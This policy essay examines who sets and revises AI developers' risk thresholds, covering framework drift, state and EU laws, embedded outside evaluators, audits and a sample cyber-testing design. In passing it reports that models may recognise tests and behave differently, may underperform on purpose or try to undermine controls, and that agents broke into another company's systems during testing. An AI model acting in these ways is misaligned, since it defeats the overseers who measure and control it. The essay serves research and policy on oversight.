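Banks can check their estimates of default against whether borrowers repay, and anyone with the right equipment can check a carmaker's emissions figures. A developer's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to check, because a catastrophe may never happen or may happen only once. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and the true figure is 1 in 50. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent if the developer were right and 82 per cent at the true figure. A clean record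 would therefore favour the developer's estimate by a factor of only 1.2, even though that estimate was 20 times too low.

This makes drift more likely and harder to prove. Economists had hundreds of thousands of observations to show that German banks' risk estimates were too low, but nobody will have comparable data on AI catastrophes. A model's capabilities are easier to check than the harm to expect from it, because many people try out a model once it is public. That doesn't help with models a company uses only internally.

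AI measurement is also a young science, so developers often have honest reasons to change their tests. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from all the available evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. An evaluator that runs out of hard tasks has to write new ones, so a new AI test is weaker evidence of drift than a sudden change to a measure that banks have used for years.

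If companies changed their frameworks honestly, one might expect them to tighten some rules and loosen others. Zhu found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75 per cent, weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a less prominent or non-binding place. This looks like drift, but honest learning could also mostly loosen the rules, because companies wrote their first frameworks with little evidence and may have made them too strict. The count also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of these counts as a tightening, companies tightened their frameworks about 250 times and loosened them 230 times.

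Neither total accounts for how much each change matters, and a new duty to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to pause. The coding also depended on Zhu's judgement and on Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study. Recoding a sample of 50 commitments with two other Claude models showed somewhat less weakening, 77 to 78 per cent compared with 85 per cent in the original coding of that sample. The direction of the result therefore looks fairly robust, but the study did not test whether companies had evidence to justify the changes.

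Poor measurement is a reason to revise tests often, but also to set thresholds cautiously. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. Ziosi and colleagues note in their survey of open problems that developers often fail to include one.

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Unlike Volkswagen's cars, which engineers had to programme to recognise a test, an AI model might mislead a developer that is trying to measure it honestly.

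### The case for letting developers set thresholds

The best argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that they know the most about their models. They see them months before anyone else, and METR underestimated Anthropic's rate of progress until it saw data on unreleased models.

Developers can also revise their policies quickly. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, while Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Because each company writes its own framework, companies can try different approaches. Capability thresholds came from developers, and some frameworks provide for reporting serious incidents, which the general risk standards in the comparison do not explicitly address.

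A law can also lock in a bad rule. The first American rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking might be hazardous, the kind the companies had lobbied for. Bommasani and colleagues point out that weak federal regulation also overrode states' attempts to do more.

Something similar could happen with AI. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for AI-driven research, based on how fast a company's models improve:

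r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)

where Cₙ is the capability score of the company's newest leading model, Cₙ₋ₖ is the score of an earlier one, and tₙ and tₙ₋ₖ are their release dates. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times a baseline rate over three months or more. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year, they would have to rise by at least 12.5 points in three months. Anthropic's own threshold requires only a doubling, or 5 points in three months. The two measures are not exactly comparable, but the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic in October, about a factor of two, would fall far short of the proposed common threshold.

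The best reply is that these are mostly reasons to involve developers rather than let them decide alone. A drug company knows its drug better than the FDA does, so it designs the trial, but it needs the FDA's consent to change an agreed plan. A common minimum threshold would not prevent Anthropic from keeping a stricter one. A law can also include a procedure for updating its thresholds, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and for replacing the measure if it stops working.

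Waiting can also make a bad arrangement harder to change. By 1976, computer scientists were writing about how difficult it was to secure operating systems. In 1988, a student's program spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all machines on the internet within a day. The government convicted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these were very hard to remove by the time the internet had become a commercial network.

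Letting companies experiment is useful only if others can learn from the results, which is difficult when companies do not explain their thresholds or say what they have changed. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation could build much of what formal regulation would later need, but would probably not be enough by itself. The record since then fits both parts of that judgement.

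### Four predictions

The argument from other industries leads to four predictions about what AI developers do. The table shows how well each fits the record up to early December 2026.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers loosen thresholds or safeguards as models approach them | Thresholds stay the same or become stricter as models get close | Supported |
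| Developers treat ambiguous results as below the threshold | Developers often treat doubtful models as if they had crossed | Contradicted as a general rule |
| Outside evaluators find more capability or risk than developers do | Outside readings are about the same or lower | Undecided |
| Drift increases with the cost of crossing | Developers admit expensive crossings as readily as cheap ones | Undecided |

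Developers may loosen their thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard the same month it first had to apply it. It also removed its lower threshold for automated research two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had crossed it. But Google DeepMind's latest revision in Zhu's data strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which revises its policy often and documents its changes unusually well. A developer acting in good faith would also re-examine a threshold when a model came close, so the timing supports the argument but doesn't prove drift.

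**Ambiguous results.** OpenAI's treatment of Astra contradicts this prediction, as do earlier cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In 2026, however, Anthropic twice judged ambiguous results for automated research to be below the threshold. Developers clearly do not always choose the convenient reading, but how often they do is unknown, because outsiders may never hear about ambiguous results that companies quietly dismissed.

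METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's research was moving faster than the company's public account suggested, though its estimate was close to the company's private account. METR had earlier underestimated the company's progress. Its assessments are also not fully independent, since it relied partly on information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5's abilities were roughly in line with the existing trend. A fair test of outside assessment would need several evaluators, more than one company, and results that the companies could not withhold.

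**Consequences of crossing a threshold.** The crossings that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 did not require a long halt, and Anthropic had by then dropped its promise to pause. Collman and colleagues point out that it had already removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This fits the prediction, but there has been no crossing that required a long halt to compare with these. The cleanest test would compare how one developer treats similar evidence at a threshold that requires a long halt and at one that does not, much as economists compared German banks' estimates under two sets of rules.

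Mowshowitz argues instead that developers take their rules seriously but not literally, moving a threshold if crossing it looks harmless but treating a model as having crossed it when the danger is obvious. This explains OpenAI's treatment of Astra about as well as the cost of crossing does, because the danger was fairly clear and the delay lasted only weeks. The two explanations predict different outcomes for a model that is obviously dangerous and very expensive to hold back. Anthropic's decision on 30 November to pause the general release of new advanced models could become the first such case, depending on how long the pause lasts and what the company requires to end it.

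## Outside checks on AI developers today

California and the European Union now regulate how the largest AI developers manage severe risks, and New York will start in January 2027. Outside evaluators have also started working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements make it harder for developers to hide what they do with their risk thresholds, but they mostly still let developers set those thresholds themselves.

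### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A developer with advanced models and more than $500 million in yearly revenue must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill summary reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), says the law aims to make developers more transparent about how they define and assess their thresholds. The framework must explain how the company does this, but the law sets no capability threshold for the company.

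Under *SB 53*, a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of misreporting, releasing a model three months early was worth $100 million. A single $1 million penalty would not deter that misreporting, even if the attorney general were certain to discover it.

If a developer makes a material change to its framework, the law requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This should reduce the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, but it does not stop a developer from loosening its rules. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

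Much depends on how a framework is worded, and the developer that wrote it can also give the most authoritative account of what it meant. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards that were missing. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

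In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits. Under the bill, a court could have found a risk unacceptable even if the developer's framework allowed it.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53. Higher penalties would give developers more reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write looser ones. To prevent looser frameworks, the law would have to set minimum thresholds or let a regulator reject weak frameworks.

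### New York and the European Union

The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act included a similar ban, prohibiting developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025. The final law omits the ban, and its duties closely follow California's. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

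The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter commits a company to "specifying systemic risk acceptance criteria" and going ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still sets the threshold and makes the first judgement, but it has to justify its criteria and send its framework to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also use independent evaluators unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

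Companies don't have to sign the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to test models itself and, if necessary, order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Of the checks in the table, this one does the most to take the final judgement away from the developer.

| | California | New York | European Union |
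|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who writes the capability threshold | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must justify it |
| Who runs the tests | Developer | Developer | Developer, usually with outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own |
| Who can overrule the developer's judgement | A court, if the developer broke its framework or misled the public | A court, on similar grounds | The Commission, subject to appeal |
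| Who can revise the threshold | Developer, which must publish its reasons | Developer, which must publish its reasons | Developer, which must explain the change to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion. By Becker's formula, this would deter a violation worth €100 million to the company if the chance of a full fine were above 6.7 per cent. The Commission would still have to show that the company had broken its duties, which is difficult when neither the act nor the code gives a number for acceptable risk.

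The US federal government has relied on promises. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord's commitments are the "morally binding" ones that Duball reported, and a federal agency cannot fine a company for breaking them.

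### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that by mid-October six METR employees had started work at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions. This arrangement improves on the review of the misalignment section that month, which Anthropic could have blocked.

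A developer with the right to redact an outside assessment can still withhold much of its evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment of the pace of research.

Outside assessments can be published without heavy redaction. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

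METR has less power over Anthropic than a bank supervisor has over a bank. The European Central Bank can inspect a bank without its consent and order it to hold more capital. METR works at Anthropic by invitation and has no power to delay a model's release.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Ties that close might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

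The criticism is fair about METR's authority, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss its work. Just after Anthropic had applied to sell shares, METR published conclusions that the company would probably have preferred to avoid. A group with no social ties to the industry might also struggle to recruit people who understand the models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators have also been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI.

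### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first three mainly test models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

The access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements and that no standards for them exist yet. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's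 access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic invites the evaluator | OpenAI invites the evaluator and approves each staff member |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| Who pays | Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should not depend on it financially | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing and equipment |
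| What the evaluator sees | Internal tools, with access similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What stays private | Sensitive information that Anthropic redacts | Non-public information that OpenAI redacts, and all results on models used only internally |
| Can the evaluator stop a model? | No | No |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but published results are their only way to learn about a model restricted to OpenAI's staff. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can delay a release, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

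Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on later models, and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

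Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a month. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. This situation is plausible, since Anthropic's biological-weapons filters failed in a way that also switched off the logging.

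In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. An inconclusive report could mean that the models are hard to assess or that OpenAI withheld evidence, so Apollo's right to explain the limits on its access is very important.

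The new terms are still better than the old ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published a year earlier, includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to submit research publications to OpenAI for written approval and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI offered all its testers payment that did not depend on their results, and some declined it.

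OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is standard practice for security flaws, which criminals could exploit. For other findings, it may mean that a report on a serious failure comes out together with the news that OpenAI has fixed it.

Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to a developer has a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

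The first assessments focus on whether models behave as OpenAI intends and whether its monitoring works. None is meant to determine whether a model qualifies as High or Critical under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI lets outsiders run some tests, but it still sets its capability thresholds, can revise them, and judges whether a model has crossed them.

### Government testing

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, usually with the developers' agreement. They don't depend on developers for money and can draw on intelligence agencies' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. But neither can stop a release on its own authority, and political pressure can affect them, as the reports about the US centre's informal ties to a White House office suggest.

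Government testers can also make mistakes. OpenAI described incidents in outside cyber tests of its models. In one, the UK institute had deliberately given the models internet access to make conditions closer to a real attack, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. In another, Irregular, a private testing company, meant to isolate its test from the internet but set it up wrongly. Outside testing removes the developer's control over the measurement, but another organisation then has to contain a potentially dangerous model.

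### Audits with levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of whole AI companies, including how they use models internally, protect them from theft and make safety decisions. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

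Auditors would state how much confidence each audit justifies, using four levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more private information and covers more of the company, and the proposal recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

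The levels would help readers judge how much to trust a finding of low risk, which is weaker when it is based on a company's own account than when auditors could look for evidence themselves. Audit findings would also expire when an important assumption stopped being true, for example because the developer had retrained the model.

Auditors would compare the company's practices with its own policy, the law and industry best practice. If the law contains no threshold, an audit could find that a company had fully complied with a weak policy. Auditors would do much of the measuring and some of the judging, but they could not write or revise the threshold.

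Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public, since people can't develop standards from judgements they can't examine. Her objection is strongest for misalignment. Cyber tests give clearer results because an attack on a test system either succeeds or fails.

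### Registered tests, default safeguards and shared thresholds

A developer could register its tests in advance, as drug companies register trials. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a related approach in which developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to disprove them. If OpenAI had published in July how many systems counted as "many", nobody would have had to decide the number after seeing Astra's scores. The developer would keep all four powers, but it would have to use two of them, writing the threshold and choosing the test, before it knew the result.

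Another proposal is to require safeguards unless the developer proves that a model doesn't need them. In the earlier example of a model slightly above the threshold, putting the burden of proof on the developer raised the model's chance of getting safeguards from 13 to more than 98 per cent. Developers would also benefit from better tests, since an ambiguous result would leave the safeguards in place. OpenAI voluntarily applied a rule like this to Astra, but such a rule would be an outside check only if someone other than the developer judged the proof.

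In November 2026 OpenAI called for developers to adopt shared thresholds, but it did not specify a number or who would enforce them. Shared thresholds could keep companies from using one another's weak rules as an excuse. However, European carmakers had shared voluntary targets for carbon dioxide before the EU made its limits binding, and emissions changed little under the voluntary targets.

In most AI companies today, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes three steps, which differ in how much they require of other people. A company can publish who is able to stop a model without waiting for anyone, a contract could give that power to an outsider, and a law could make the arrangement permanent.

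### A worked design for a cyber threshold

Suppose a government wants to control the release of models that can attack many well-defended computer systems without human help. It could combine a limit that ignores the developer's risk estimate, an independent test and a plan fixed in advance:

1. Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the size at which SB 53 begins to apply, initially goes only to vetted security teams.
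2. Before training ends, the developer and a public testing institute register a plan. It states which tools the model will have, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a successful attack.
3. The institute then draws 30 well-defended systems at random from a larger private collection and tests a version of the model that does not refuse cyber tasks.
4. If the model breaks into fewer than three, the developer can release it generally. Otherwise the restriction stays.

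The numbers are only illustrative, but they make it possible to calculate how often the test would fail. If a model has the same chance p of breaking into each of n systems, independently of the others, its chance of breaking into fewer than c is

P(fewer than c) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of n. The table compares a dangerous model, which can break into a quarter of such systems, with a much weaker one that can break into one in 50.

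| Systems tested | Successful attacks that keep the restriction | Chance of wrongly clearing the dangerous model | Chance of restricting the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 or more | 3% | 22% |
| 12 | 2 or more | 16% | 2% |
| 12 | 3 or more | 39% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 3 or more | 1% | 2% |

With 12 systems, a stricter rule catches more dangerous models but also restricts more weak ones. Testing 30 systems reduces both errors to about 1 or 2 per cent. This assumes that the systems are different. If most of them run the same browser, one flaw could compromise them all, and the test would be much less informative than one using 30 separate systems.

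If each system takes $100,000 of expert time and computing, testing 30 costs $3 million. The delay costs far more. At $40 million a week, the figure from the earlier publicity example, a three-week test costs the developer $120 million, minus whatever it earns from the vetted teams. The 18 extra systems add $1.8 million, which is less than the cost of eight hours of delay. A government that wants to save money should therefore shorten the delay before it considers a smaller test, for instance by preparing the systems while the model is still in training. Registering the plan takes only some staff time.

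The developer could pay for the test with a fixed fee to a central fund, as in Gujarat. Three weeks is less than the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the release.

The size limit could fail because smaller models become more dangerous as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then after two years a developer needs only a ninth of the computing power to reach the same ability. The limit would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to cover equally capable models. Developers would lobby against lowering it, with some justification, because the limit would also delay many large models that are not especially capable of cyberattacks.

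The test could fail if the institute gives the model poor tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots, which would badly underestimate a model that can work for hours with software. A model might also underperform on purpose, so testers should be able to read its unedited reasoning for signs of this. Without enough isolation, the model could attack real systems during the test, but too much isolation makes the test unrealistic.

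The plan could fail if a developer submitted an early version of its model and kept training it after the test. The institute would need to record which version it tested and repeat the test after substantial changes. If the plan contained a real mistake, both sides should be able to correct it, but only with the institute's consent and a public explanation. The institute could also become too close to the developers, so another body should occasionally repeat its tests without warning.

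The design has a larger gap, because it controls only release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. To cover internal use, the institute would have to test models during training and have the power to stop a run. That would cost more and require much deeper access than Transluce has at OpenAI, and a developer would be unlikely to accept it unless its competitors had to as well.
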